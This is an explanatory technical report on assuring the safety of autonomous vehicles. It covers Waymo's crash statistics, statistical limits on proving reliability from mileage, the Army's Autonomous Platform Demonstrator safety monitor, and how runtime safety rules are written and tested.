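The last row is based on very few crashes. The percentages imply about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is still unlikely to explain a gap this large, because a fleet that has had three such crashes might have a true average as high as nine over the same distance, which would be about 85% below the benchmark. There were 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The smallest improvement was in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169 expected.

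Most of the doubts about these figures concern the human benchmark. Waymo takes it from police records in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. It raises the benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police, a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. It makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses vehicle age by comparing Waymo with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

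Waymo produces the comparison itself, but it publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a reporter for Understanding AI read the company's federal reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and plausibly shared the blame. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica at 6 mph after braking from 17 mph. Waymo's other possible mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad place or for too long.

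The record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the surface streets of these areas.

### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's result would have fallen just short of 95% confidence, since human drivers at that rate would have about a 6% chance of driving that far without a death.

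There is one known death in a crash involving a driverless Waymo, although the crash is weak evidence about the quality of the driving. According to an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. If this were the only death in all of Waymo's driverless miles, the upper 95% limit on Waymo's fatality rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.02. A fleet of average human drivers would have about a 24% chance of having no more than one death over the same distance.

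The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, and because it counts deaths per mile, whereas Waymo's crash statistics count each Waymo vehicle involved in a crash. According to Waymo, an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a robotaxi can easily be involved in a fatal crash that another driver caused. A fair test would compare involvement in fatal crashes on the same streets.

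Indirect evidence suggests that Waymo's cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They have far fewer serious crashes, and the company designs them not to speed. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans had caused all of these crashes, so the reconstructions would not include kinds of fatal crash that only a learned driver might cause.

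### New software, new cities and rare events

The rule of three assumes that the system being tested stays the same, but robotaxi software is updated over time. Waymo pools crashes across all its software and hardware versions because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but it doesn't show that the latest version is as safe as the average of its predecessors. Waymo covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, one version would have to stay unchanged for about 18 months to accumulate 294 million miles.

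Software changes do not always work as intended. Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and the company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), the regulator a year later began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it was installed. The software was not always the only cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt, so a count of injury crashes would not include the incident.

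Results from one city may not apply in another. The human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate ranges from 65% below the benchmark in Los Angeles to 90% below it in San Francisco. None of the five areas gets much snow, but in July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon drive without a specialist on board in Denver, where snow is common. It was also fitting the sixth generation of its system to a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026 to fix how the cars handled construction zones.

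Rare events are a problem even if nothing changes. Suppose a driving system has ten hidden faults, each of which causes a dangerous situation once per 500 million miles on average. After 271 million miles, about six of the ten would not yet have caused one. Even if the company repaired the other four perfectly, those six would cause a dangerous situation about every 86 million miles. A larger fleet would encounter these faults sooner, but with passengers on board.

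Waymo decides whether a release is ready by checking it against acceptance criteria and making a safety case. It does not use its mileage as a substitute for this process, but uses the crash record afterward to check whether those methods work.

### Prior confidence and staged deployment

Operating experience is stronger evidence of reliability when there is already good reason to trust the system. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby put its chance of surviving another n hours at about 50–50. Treating every possible failure rate as equally likely beforehand gives this result. The chance of t more hours without a failure is then n/(n + t), which is one half for t = n and one in eleven for t = 10n.

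Now suppose that the engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that n hours without a failure then make another 10n likely. The method is called conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference means updating a prior probability with new evidence, and the conservative part is to assume the worst about whatever the engineers do not know. If p is the prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults, and λ is the failure rate if there are some, the chance of t more failure-free hours is

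[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(n + t))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)]

Nobody knows λ, so the engineers use the value that gives the lowest answer. A very high λ would probably have caused a failure during the test already, and a very low one would probably not cause a failure in the next period either, so the worst case lies in between. For t = 10n, the formula gives these results:

| Prior confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Lowest chance of 10n more hours without a failure |
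|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

Most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The test adds little, but it rules out faults that would have shown up quickly.

Bootstrapping applies this reasoning in stages. A system may need to run for a billion hours without a failure over the lifetime of the whole fleet, but in its first year only a few copies will be in use, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that first year. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours can justify up to a million more, and so on, reaching a billion hours in five tenfold steps from the original 10,000.

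Philip Koopman has objected to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. The problem is that, by the formula for a system about which nothing else is known, a company that expanded its driving tenfold at each stage would have only a one in eleven chance of getting through the next stage without a failure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence, but points out that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. They agree, but reply that this is ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage, and successful operation then reduces the estimated risk further.

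The reply is persuasive for an aircraft computer if engineers have examined its whole design, but it is harder to apply to a robotaxi. Pedestrians share the early risk without having chosen to be early users, so someone else has to decide how much risk is tolerable for them. A bigger difficulty is that the prior rests on a thorough understanding of the design, which learned components do not allow. No engineer would claim 95% confidence that a pedestrian detector has no dangerous faults. A developer could aim for a weaker prior, such as confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, but would still need evidence for it other than the mileage.

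Bootstrapping also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Aviation handles surprises by investigating every incident and repairing the fault, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which even imperfect repairs improve long-run safety. But if the repair consists of retraining a network, the failure-free hours were recorded with the old network, not the new one.

### Dividing the burden between driver and monitor

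A safety monitor would lower the reliability that the mileage has to demonstrate for the learned driver. If the monitor misses at most one in a thousand of the dangerous situations that the driver creates, the driver can create one per million hours and the car can still meet the billion-hour target. This holds only if the monitor does not tend to miss the very situations that the driver creates.

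By the rule of three, demonstrating the driver's share takes three million hours of driving without a dangerous situation. At 30 mph, this is 90 million miles, which Waymo's fleet could cover in five or six months at its second-quarter 2026 pace. Without the monitor, the same fleet would need about 450 years.

Engineers can gather evidence for the monitor's share without waiting for rare events on the road, because they can stage dangerous situations on a track or in simulation. If the staged situations are typical of the real ones, 3,000 of them without a miss would support the figure of one in a thousand. Engineers can also develop the monitor to a high integrity level, which gives them the prior confidence they lack for the learned driver. When the company retrains the driver, the monitor's code stays the same, so the evidence that the code is correct remains valid. However, the new driver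 may create kinds of dangerous situations that the engineers never staged.

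## The Autonomous Platform Demonstrator: five rules and a small monitor

The Autonomous Platform Demonstrator (APD) was a six-wheeled, hybrid-electric military vehicle with no driver on board. Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) developed it with US Army funding. According to NREC's *Autonomous Platform Demonstrator*, it was the first unmanned ground vehicle to use the centre's Safety Monitor. Wagner and colleagues presented the monitor's design in October 2009, when the vehicle's target weight was 8,500 kg and its target speed was 80 km/h.

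The U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008) reports that unmanned vehicles had often moved out of control because of radio interference, mechanical failures or software design. The Army therefore already required an emergency stop, separate from the onboard computers, that an independent observer could trigger, and a fail-safe mechanical device to apply the brakes. The Center's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010) required testers of remotely driven vehicles to set stand-off distances (how far away people must stay) and to allow for uncommanded movement and acceleration at full throttle.

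Wagner and colleagues accepted barriers and large stand-off distances during testing but considered them infeasible in real operations, where soldiers would work beside the vehicle. Their monitor could trigger the emergency stop without waiting for an observer to notice a problem. Its two initial goals were to ensure that the vehicle stopped when the operator commanded it and kept to a speed limit set by the operator.

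### From a fault model to four rules

The design process had eight steps:

1. Build a fault model.
2. Reduce the hazards with electromechanical safeguards.
3. Identify the high-priority hazards that remain.
4. Define each remaining hazard by its observable behaviour, which gives the safety invariants.
5. Design a way to sense whether each invariant holds.
6. Design a way to make the vehicle safe when one does not.
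7. Build the monitor.
8. Test the monitor against its requirements.

The engineers also had to add the new sensors and safety devices to the fault model, because these can fail too.

The fault model was a fault tree, which starts with an unwanted event, such as the vehicle driving on after a stop command, and works backwards to the faults that could cause it. Duplicate hardware already covered some of the faults. For the others, the engineers looked for a sign that a simple computer could detect. In the table, the operator interface is the equipment that receives the operator's commands, and the vehicle controller is the software that drives the vehicle in response to them.

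| Fault | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| The interface's emergency-stop relay sticks closed | The interface reports a stop command, but the relay is still closed |
| The operator interface fails | Its regular "heartbeat" messages stop |
| Communication between the interface and the vehicle controller fails | Valid heartbeats from one or the other stop |
| The vehicle controller misreads the speed limit, fails to store it or fails to apply it | The vehicle exceeds the limit |
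| The control of the wheel motors fails | The vehicle exceeds the limit |

Several faults can make the vehicle go too fast, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. The monitor checks only the speed, so it does not have to distinguish between them. Wagner and colleagues described their invariants as an outer bound on safe behaviour, so they did not have to list every detailed cause.

The signs led to four rules. The monitor stops the vehicle if:

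1. the operator commands an emergency stop,
2. the operator interface is inactive,
3. the vehicle controller is inactive, or
4. the vehicle exceeds the speed limit set through the operator interface.

Strictly, the invariants are the opposites of these conditions, for example that the vehicle controller is active.

The monitor checks the first two rules by reading the data packets from the operator interface. Each packet includes an error-detection code, so the monitor can reject corrupted packets. It checks the third rule by listening for the driving commands that the vehicle controller sends. This detects a controller that has stopped sending commands, but not one that is sending valid commands to drive in the wrong direction.

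### Brakes that nothing can override

Wagner and colleagues required the means of stopping the vehicle to be fail-safe, independent of everything not safety-critical, and impossible to override or disable. On the APD, a separate emergency-stop controller applied mechanical brakes if any of several electrical inputs went low. The monitor controlled one of these inputs.

With this wiring, the monitor can always stop the vehicle but cannot keep it moving when another input triggers a stop. The navigation software cannot cancel a stop with a "keep driving" message either, because no input has that effect. A broken wire or a loss of power in the monitor should also make the signal drop, which would apply the brakes.

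### The motor controllers and the fifth rule

In the first version of the design, the wheel motors' electronic controllers reported each wheel's speed over the vehicle's data network, and the monitor averaged these readings. When the engineers updated the fault model, they found that the monitor itself might fail to measure the speed, which was a new high-priority hazard.

The motor controllers came from a supplier as closed units, so the engineers could not verify them thoroughly. The units might report false speeds, a change to their built-in software might have unintended effects, or the resolvers (the sensors that measure the motors' rotation) might fail. If the limit were 40 km/h and the vehicle were travelling at 60, a false reading of 30 would hide the violation. The units also drove the wheels, so a single fault could both make the vehicle speed up and falsify the speed reading.

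The engineers therefore put Hall-effect sensors, which respond to magnetic fields, in the wheel hubs and wired them directly to the monitor, bypassing the motor controllers' software. The two kinds of sensor sat in different places, sent their data by different routes and had largely separate power supplies. This allowed the engineers to add a fifth rule, under which the monitor stops the vehicle if the two speed measurements disagree.

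With only two measurements, the monitor cannot determine which one is wrong when they disagree. A third would allow a majority vote, so the vehicle could continue after one sensor failed. Stopping at any disagreement is simpler, but it means that every sensor fault stops the vehicle.

The fifth rule is a way of using a component that nobody can inspect. The engineers added an independent measurement that would expose a wrong output from the supplier's units, rather than trying to prove the units correct. However, both measure wheel rotation, so if the wheels lock and the vehicle slides, both will read zero and the monitor will detect no disagreement.

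### Inside the monitor

The monitor's software is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few defined states. In the SAFE state, all the invariants hold and the monitor allows the vehicle to drive. If any invariant fails, the monitor enters the UNSAFE state and triggers the emergency stop. It returns to SAFE only when all the invariants hold again and the operator has sent a reset command. Without the reset, a vehicle that had braked for speeding could set off again as soon as it slowed below the limit, perhaps while someone was walking up to it.

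A third state deals with faults in the monitor itself. If any of its self-checks fails, the monitor treats its evaluation of the invariants as unreliable and halts its own program. An independent hardware watchdog then triggers the emergency stop. A watchdog is typically a timer circuit that a working program must keep resetting. If the program halts, the timer runs out, so the emergency stop does not depend on the faulty program doing anything correctly.

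In normal operation the program repeats five tasks in a fixed order. It processes the input data, evaluates the invariants, updates its state, sets the emergency-stop signal and sends a status report. The engineers planned to use as few interrupts as possible. An interrupt makes a processor leave its current task to handle an event. Because interrupts can arrive at almost any moment, they greatly increase the number of possible sequences a tester has to consider.

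The monitor also separates the processing of sensor data from the rules. One part converts the Hall sensors' signals into a speed, and another evaluates simple true-or-false conditions, such as whether that speed is above the limit. A reviewer can therefore check the arithmetic and the rules separately.

### How far people must stand from the vehicle

The distance people must keep from the vehicle depends on how far it can travel after a fault before it stops. In a talk summarised in Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015), Wagner divided the stopping time into human reaction time, signal delays and braking time. An onboard monitor removes the human reaction time and can stop the vehicle sooner.

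If the brakes take effect after a delay of *t* seconds, and the vehicle then slows steadily from speed *v* at a rate *a*, it travels

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the vehicle controller freezes at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, and the brakes can slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. An observer takes 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and press the emergency stop, the radio signal takes 0.3 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage. The monitor detects the missing commands after 0.1 seconds, and the brakes again take 0.2 seconds. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from the APD.

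Suppose instead that the vehicle is limited to 10 km/h because people are nearby, and a fault applies full throttle just as it reaches the limit. According to Automate's *Nine-Ton Autonomous Robot, Tactical Vehicle with 50 Integrated Survivability Technologies* (2010), the APD took 10.5 seconds to reach 30 mph, gaining an average of about 1.3 metres per second every second. With the same delays, the distances are as follows.

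| Fault | Stop triggered by | Distance before the brakes act | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller freezes at 80 km/h | Observer | 44 m | 49 m | 94 m |
| Controller freezes at 80 km/h | Monitor | 7 m | 49 m | 56 m |
| Full throttle from 10 km/h | Observer | 8 m | 3 m | 11 m |
| Full throttle from 10 km/h | Monitor | 0.9 m | 1.0 m | 1.9 m |

At 80 km/h, the monitor shortens the stopping distance by 38 metres, but the vehicle would still need 49 metres to brake even with an instant reaction. On loose ground with half the grip, the braking distance would double to 99 metres.

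The monitor helps more by making a low speed limit reliable. Without a reliable limit, people have to allow for whatever speed the vehicle might reach, but with one of 10 km/h, the required distance falls to about 2 metres plus a safety margin. The observer's figure of 11 metres is probably too favourable, because a person would struggle to notice a vehicle speeding up from 10 km/h to 11.

### The cost of assurance

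Without a monitor, engineers would have to trust every component between the operator's speed-limit switch and the wheels, including the code that reads the message, the stored limit, the code that restricts the driving commands and the supplier's motor controllers. Wagner and colleagues wanted to keep safety-critical functions out of the vehicle controller, which could then stay complex and flexible. They called this firewalling safety criticality to a small set of components. The D + QM split in ISO 26262 has the same purpose.

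The 2009 design did not depend on how the vehicle controller was developed, so the same reasoning extends to learned software. Koopman and Wagner argued in 2016 that if all the safety requirements are assigned to the monitor, a failure of the learned software is only a "drivability" problem. The vehicle may stop for no good reason or fail to finish its journey, but it should not hurt anyone.

Wagner and colleagues wrote that projects typically spend 80% of their resources on verification and validation. They gave no source for the figure, so it is best read as an estimate from experienced engineers. At that rate, halving the cost of verification and validation on a $10 million project would save $4 million, while development tools that halved the cost of everything else would save $1 million. Wagner and colleagues therefore expected more from simplifying the checks than from better tools.

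The saving can recur each time engineers change the vehicle's software, as long as the monitor still covers the hazards the new version can create. *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan, 2025) presented a safety approach for military and civilian vehicles that lets developers change the autonomy quickly, even though it is complex and uses open-source software extensively.

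Concentrating the effort on a small program also has a mathematical justification. Rushby, in *Composing Safe Systems*, suggested that a very simple monitor might be "possibly perfect", meaning that engineers could assign a probability to its having no faults. The chance that the whole system fails is then roughly the chance that the monitored function fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. If the vehicle controller creates a dangerous situation on one mission in a thousand, and the engineers are 99% confident that the monitor is perfect, the combined risk is about one in 100,000 missions. For this calculation, a monitor counts as perfect only if its rules are also correct and complete.

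A function stops being safety-critical only if the monitor can prevent every hazard the function can cause. The APD's five rules covered excessive speed and failures to stop but did not restrict steering, so a steering fault could still send the vehicle towards someone at a permitted speed. This mattered less while people stayed far away. If the vehicle operated among soldiers, its steering and obstacle-avoidance software would still be safety-critical, and the project would still have to pay to assure it.

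The trusted part of the vehicle also included more than the monitor's program: the Hall sensors, the emergency-stop controller, the brakes and part of the operator interface. The interface mattered because the monitor would enforce a limit of 80 km/h if the interface sent 80 when the operator had chosen 10.

### Tests for each rule

Each invariant is a requirement that engineers can test directly. Wagner and colleagues planned three kinds of test and a code review for every one. For the speed limit, the plan works out roughly like this:

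- In a system test, the vehicle exceeds its limit, for example by driving at 25 km/h with the limit set to 20, and the testers check that the monitor triggers the emergency stop.
- In a bench test, engineers feed the monitor invalid signals, such as a corrupted packet from the operator interface, and check that it again triggers the stop.
- In a unit test, they check that the program enters the UNSAFE state when the speed rule fails alone or together with other rules, in any order over time.
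- In a code review, people check that the program processes the input data correctly. If a programmer had entered the wrong wheel diameter, the monitor would compare the wrong speed with the limit, and a test of the comparison alone would not reveal the mistake.

The engineers also planned to prove and document that the braking system was fail-safe.

The unit tests show that a small monitor is much easier to test than a navigation system, whose possible inputs nobody could list. At any moment, each of the five rules is either satisfied or violated, which gives 32 combinations, and 31 of them should stop the vehicle. There are only 1,024 possible transitions between combinations (including no change), so a computer could quickly test them all. Longer sequences add more cases, but the program has only three main states.

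Another practical benefit, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, is that engineers can test the vehicle's safe behaviour independently. A safety team does not need to wait for the finished navigation software or know how it chooses a route.

### Reports from the trials

The 2009 presentation described a design and a test plan, and the vehicle's trials came later. *Army testing rugged, autonomous robot vehicle* (Osborn and Kerbrat, 2010) describes tests at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. By June 2010 the APD had driven almost 3,000 km in eight months and met 95% of its targets. Army engineers had tested it on slopes, tested its brakes and begun high-speed lane changes, which are hard for a vehicle that steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. The article includes robotic safety systems among the technologies on trial but gives no results for the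 monitor.

Koopman and Wagner reported "significant success" with monitors in 2016 and gave the APD's over-speed shutdown as an example. This suggests that the monitor worked on the vehicle, but they gave no figures for its interventions, coverage or false alarms.

Even 3,000 km without a dangerous failure would be weak evidence of safety, because it would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once per 1,000 km (by the rule of three). The case for the monitor therefore rests mainly on its simple design and the tests that Wagner and colleagues planned.

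The Army later used the APD to test other control technologies. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Platform Demonstrator* now lists the project as inactive. The Army still relied on human observers after the APD. A safety observer followed every robotic combat vehicle during tests at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022, according to Defense News' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles*.

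### Hazards outside the five rules

The APD could obey all five rules and still run someone over. It had a laser scanner and obstacle-avoidance software, but the monitor used neither and had no information about where people were. A stand-off distance of 2 metres protects people only if they keep to it. If a soldier steps out one metre in front of a vehicle moving at a permitted 10 km/h, the monitor will detect no violation.

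To enforce a rule about people, the monitor would have to find them. For example, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026) includes the constraint that a mobile robot must always stay farther from any human than its braking distance. The Army has also paid for work on finding people, including a $1.7 million contract for a system that tracks pedestrians around driverless vehicles (Rees, *New Personnel Safety System for US Army Autonomous Ground Systems*, 2023).

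Turning on the spot may be another gap. The APD could do this by driving its left and right wheels in opposite directions. If the monitor counted backward rotation as negative, the average wheel speed would be close to zero during such a turn, even though the ends of the 15-foot (4.6-metre) vehicle were swinging quickly enough to hit someone nearby.

The design also treats stopping as always safe. This is reasonable for an empty vehicle on a closed test range, but less so in combat, where a stopped vehicle may block the ones following it. Koopman, in *Challenges In Representing CPS Safety*, a position paper on computer-controlled physical systems, recommended emergency shutdowns only "where doing so is safe". Braking itself can be difficult for a heavy vehicle on rough ground. The Army centre that succeeded the APD's sponsor later funded an "intelligent urgent stop" because large autonomous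 vehicles are often hard to stop safely in varying environments, according to the developer's chief technology officer in Mining Magazine's *Autonomous vehicles slowed down safely*.

Koopman and Wagner acknowledged in 2016 that engineers need to be clever in defining what "safe" means for a monitor. One difficulty is that a set of checkable rules may not cover everything in the goal it is supposed to protect. Black and Koopman (2009), whose work Wagner and colleagues cited, divided the safety goals of a semi-autonomous car into smaller goals for its subsystems and monitored both levels at run time. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the overall goals but missed others, so the smaller goals did not fully cover the original ones.

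## Writing the rules: monitors added to prototype cars and research robots

The APD's engineers could install new wheel sensors when a rule needed them. Teams that add a monitor to an existing prototype usually have less freedom, because much of the vehicle consists of closed units from suppliers. They have to write rules about quantities they can already observe.

### Listening to a car's network

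A car's computers send one another messages over a shared network, with values such as speed, requested braking and distance to the car ahead. In 2014, Kane and Koopman of Carnegie Mellon and Fuhrman of General Motors monitored an experimental car by reading only the messages it already sent over this network. They had little access to the source code. The monitor detected violations of safety rules on a simulator connected to real vehicle electronics and in logs from a prototype vehicle.

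The monitor served as a test oracle, a program that decides whether a test has passed. Oracles are hard to write for automated driving because nobody can list the correct response to every situation. A few safety rules make a partial oracle, which fails any car that breaks a rule but can miss bad driving that breaks none. Mistakes in the rules also do less harm at this stage, because a false alarm in a log only takes up some of an engineer's time, but would stop the car if the monitor were connected to the brakes.

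Kane's doctoral thesis, *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), made this into a general method. It includes templates for turning informal rules into formal ones, monitoring algorithms with proofs of correctness, and a pattern for arguing that engineers can safely attach the monitor to a vehicle. Kane also replayed recorded network traffic in real time to show that a monitor on an embedded computer could keep up. In a case study the same year, Kane and colleagues applied the approach to an autonomous research vehicle, and their algorithm found violations of several safety requirements in its test logs.

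### From a sentence to a timed formula

A rule for a car that follows another might be "if the car ahead is closer than *d*, do not accelerate for longer than *t*." To check it, the monitor first turns the network's values into statements that are true or false at each moment. Here, *close* means the gap is less than *d*, and *accelerating* means the car's speed is rising.

For the research vehicle, Kane and colleagues wrote the rules in metric temporal logic, which combines such statements with operators for time. The symbol □ means "at every moment", ◇[0,t] means "at some moment within the next *t* seconds", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". A direct translation of the rule is

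□ (close → ◇[0,t] ¬accelerating)

In words, whenever the gap is too small, there must be a moment within the next *t* seconds when the car is not accelerating.

This is slightly too strict. Suppose *d* is 10 metres and *t* is one second. The car ahead pulls away, so the gap passes 10 metres after 0.3 seconds, and the following car accelerates for three seconds to keep up. Nothing dangerous has happened, but the car has broken the formula, because the gap was too small at the start and the car was still accelerating a second later. A better translation, in which ∧ means "and", is

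□ ◇[0,t] ¬(close ∧ accelerating)

The car now violates the rule only if it is both too close and accelerating for *t* consecutive seconds. In the example, the two conditions hold together for 0.3 seconds, so there is no violation. A program can check this with a single timer that starts when both conditions hold and resets when either one ends.

The formula refers to the future, so the monitor may have to wait up to *t* seconds for a verdict. The research vehicle's algorithm gives each verdict as soon as the data allow, but it can't confirm a violation of this rule until the full *t* seconds have passed. Suppose *t* is one second and the gap is 10 metres. If the closing speed rises steadily from 3 to 5 metres per second during that second, the gap shrinks by 4 metres before the monitor reports anything. The delay doesn't matter for a test oracle, but if the monitor applies the brakes, *d*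 has to be large enough to allow for it.

### Thresholds, noise and missing information

Kane and colleagues had less trouble with the logic than with the need for approximate thresholds, noisy or slow signals, brief and harmless violations, and the absence of some necessary information from the network. The following-distance rule, with invented figures, illustrates all four problems.

There may be no written value for *d*. Ten metres is a five-second gap in a queue moving at 2 metres per second, but only a third of a second at 30 metres per second. Measuring the gap in seconds works better across speeds, but the rule then depends on two signals instead of one.

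Noise can make the monitor report false violations or miss real ones. If the monitor calculates acceleration from two speed readings 0.02 seconds apart, an error of 0.1 metres per second looks like an acceleration of 5 metres per second every second. Averaging more readings reduces the error but adds delay. A single false reading of 10.1 metres resets the timer, so a car could accelerate far too close to the one ahead without the monitor ever detecting a violation. Slow signals cause errors because they are out of date. If the network reports the gap twice a second and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the monitor's figure may be wrong by 5 metres.

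The time limit *t* allows brief violations, such as when a car is still gaining speed just before it brakes. A longer limit causes fewer false alarms but delays detection of real violations.

Missing information is harder to work around. If another driver cuts in, the gap may drop at once from 40 metres to 8 through no fault of the automated car. The automated car's own driver may also be overriding the automation by pressing the accelerator. A monitor can't detect either case unless the network carries the pedal position and a signal that the car has started following a different vehicle. Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman had to estimate the car's intended action from the few values it broadcast. They also had to decide how long the monitor should wait after a mode change before relying on those values again.

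### Robots without a safety specification

The engineers at General Motors could help decide what the rules should be, but many robot projects have never written any. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, drew on ten years of tests at NREC, the centre that built the APD. The team had tested more than 25 autonomy systems, most of which came without a testable safety specification.

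Zizyte and colleagues recorded a robot's internal messages during a normal run, replayed them with some values changed, and watched how the software responded. They checked for crashes, which are all that ordinary robustness testing covers, and also for violations of invariants such as speed limits. They then counted the bugs they would have missed without the invariant checks.

| System | Bugs found | Bugs that needed an invariant check |
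|---|---|---|
| System A, an unmanned ground vehicle platform | 27 | 22 |
| ArduPilot, drone software | 16 | 2 |
| Fetch, a warehouse robot | 12 | 4 |
| TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot | 5 | 2 |
| Niryo One, a robot arm | 1 | 1 |

System A was the only company or military system in the study with a concrete safety specification. Invariant checks found 81% of its bugs, and half of those needed a rule involving time or the system's earlier state. For the four open-source robots, the testers took rules from the online documentation, and invariant checks found 26% of the bugs. A proper specification probably helped the testers find more, but the systems differ too much for the two percentages to prove it. The testers also estimated the number of distinct bugs in the open-source robots, while the count for System A came from diagnosed bug reports sent to its developers.

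Even a speed limit is easy to get wrong. A program that rejects any command above 2 metres per second will accept a command of −100. It will also accept "not a number", the value computers use for invalid results, because the test for whether it is above 2 is false. Negative and invalid speeds broke the limit in several systems. ArduPilot could exceed the limit even with valid input, because each component of its velocity stayed within the limit while its total speed did not. For example, a drone moving forwards and sideways at 1.8 metres per second each is travelling at about 2.5 metres per second.

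When no limit was documented, Zizyte and colleagues sometimes derived one from normal behaviour, for example by flagging any gap between messages more than three times as long as the longest in a normal run. This rough threshold helped them find possible infinite loops in System A. But such rules detect unusual behaviour, which may be harmless, and miss dangers that also occur in normal runs. The testers may also have missed safety rules that the developers had in mind but never wrote down.

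A violation in a test can be a useful warning if someone acts on it. In System E, a robot designed to assist people, the testers found that the arm could hit the robot's own body. The developers did not fix the bug, and the arm later hit the body during use, damaging its gripping tool beyond repair.

Engineers could find rules more systematically. Hawkins and Ryan, of the University of York, observe that monitors often rely on whatever data are available, or on engineering judgement alone, and propose working from the safety case instead. For instance, if the safety case for a delivery robot assumes that the pavement is dry, the monitor needs a way to detect a wet one. In a thesis on monitoring drones and other autonomous machines, Schirmer (2026) shows how to turn aviation's existing safety documents into properties that a monitor can check.

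### Practitioners' objections

Even experienced engineers may not know which quantity to monitor in a learned component. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who worked on safety-critical machine learning. The interviewees came from five companies, including a car manufacturer and a developer of automated driving, and two of the ten were academic researchers with industry experience. The paper identifies 17 challenges from the interviews, in six groups.

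Five of the ten had trouble defining the metrics and limits for a monitor. Some teams hoped to use the learned model's own confidence score, but could not say how it related to correct behaviour. Four could treat the model only as a black box, so they could not explain how it might fail. One of them, who developed and tested automated driving functions, said this was partly because a supplier would not reveal the details.

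The same interviewee worried about computing power in the car and thought the monitor might need a separate device. *SENTIL* (2026) offers some reassurance. Its developers put a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, in the boot of an autonomous vehicle and drove on public roads for two hours. The computer checked 60 timed formulas 85 times a second, or 612,000 times in all, and never missed a deadline. It reported 23 violations, but some were occasions when the vehicle only came near a limit, so this is not a count of dangerous events. The trial shows that a small computer can check many rules fast enough once someone has written them and the sensor data are available.

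A developer of sensor and perception functions raised a more basic objection, that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor". The developer thought the two together should make the system safe. Heyn and colleagues agree and recommend dividing the safety requirements between the monitor and the model, which might also make the monitor faster and less restrictive.

Moving safety to the monitor is what Wagner and colleagues intended in 2009. The objection is weak for a speed limit but stronger for a rule about pedestrians, which a simple monitor may be unable to check. Dividing the requirements also adds work, because engineers then have to show that the learned component meets its share. Another interviewee, a functional-safety manager, said that keeping the two parts separate takes work too, including protected memory and safe communication.

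The interviews show that engineers who build such systems find it hard to decide what a monitor should check. They can't show how common the interviewees' views are, because there were only ten interviews and the companies' own contacts proposed the candidates.

### Deriving the monitor from a proof

Rules whose thresholds are chosen by judgement may not be strict enough. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) instead derived their monitor from a mathematical proof about how a robot moves, in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*.

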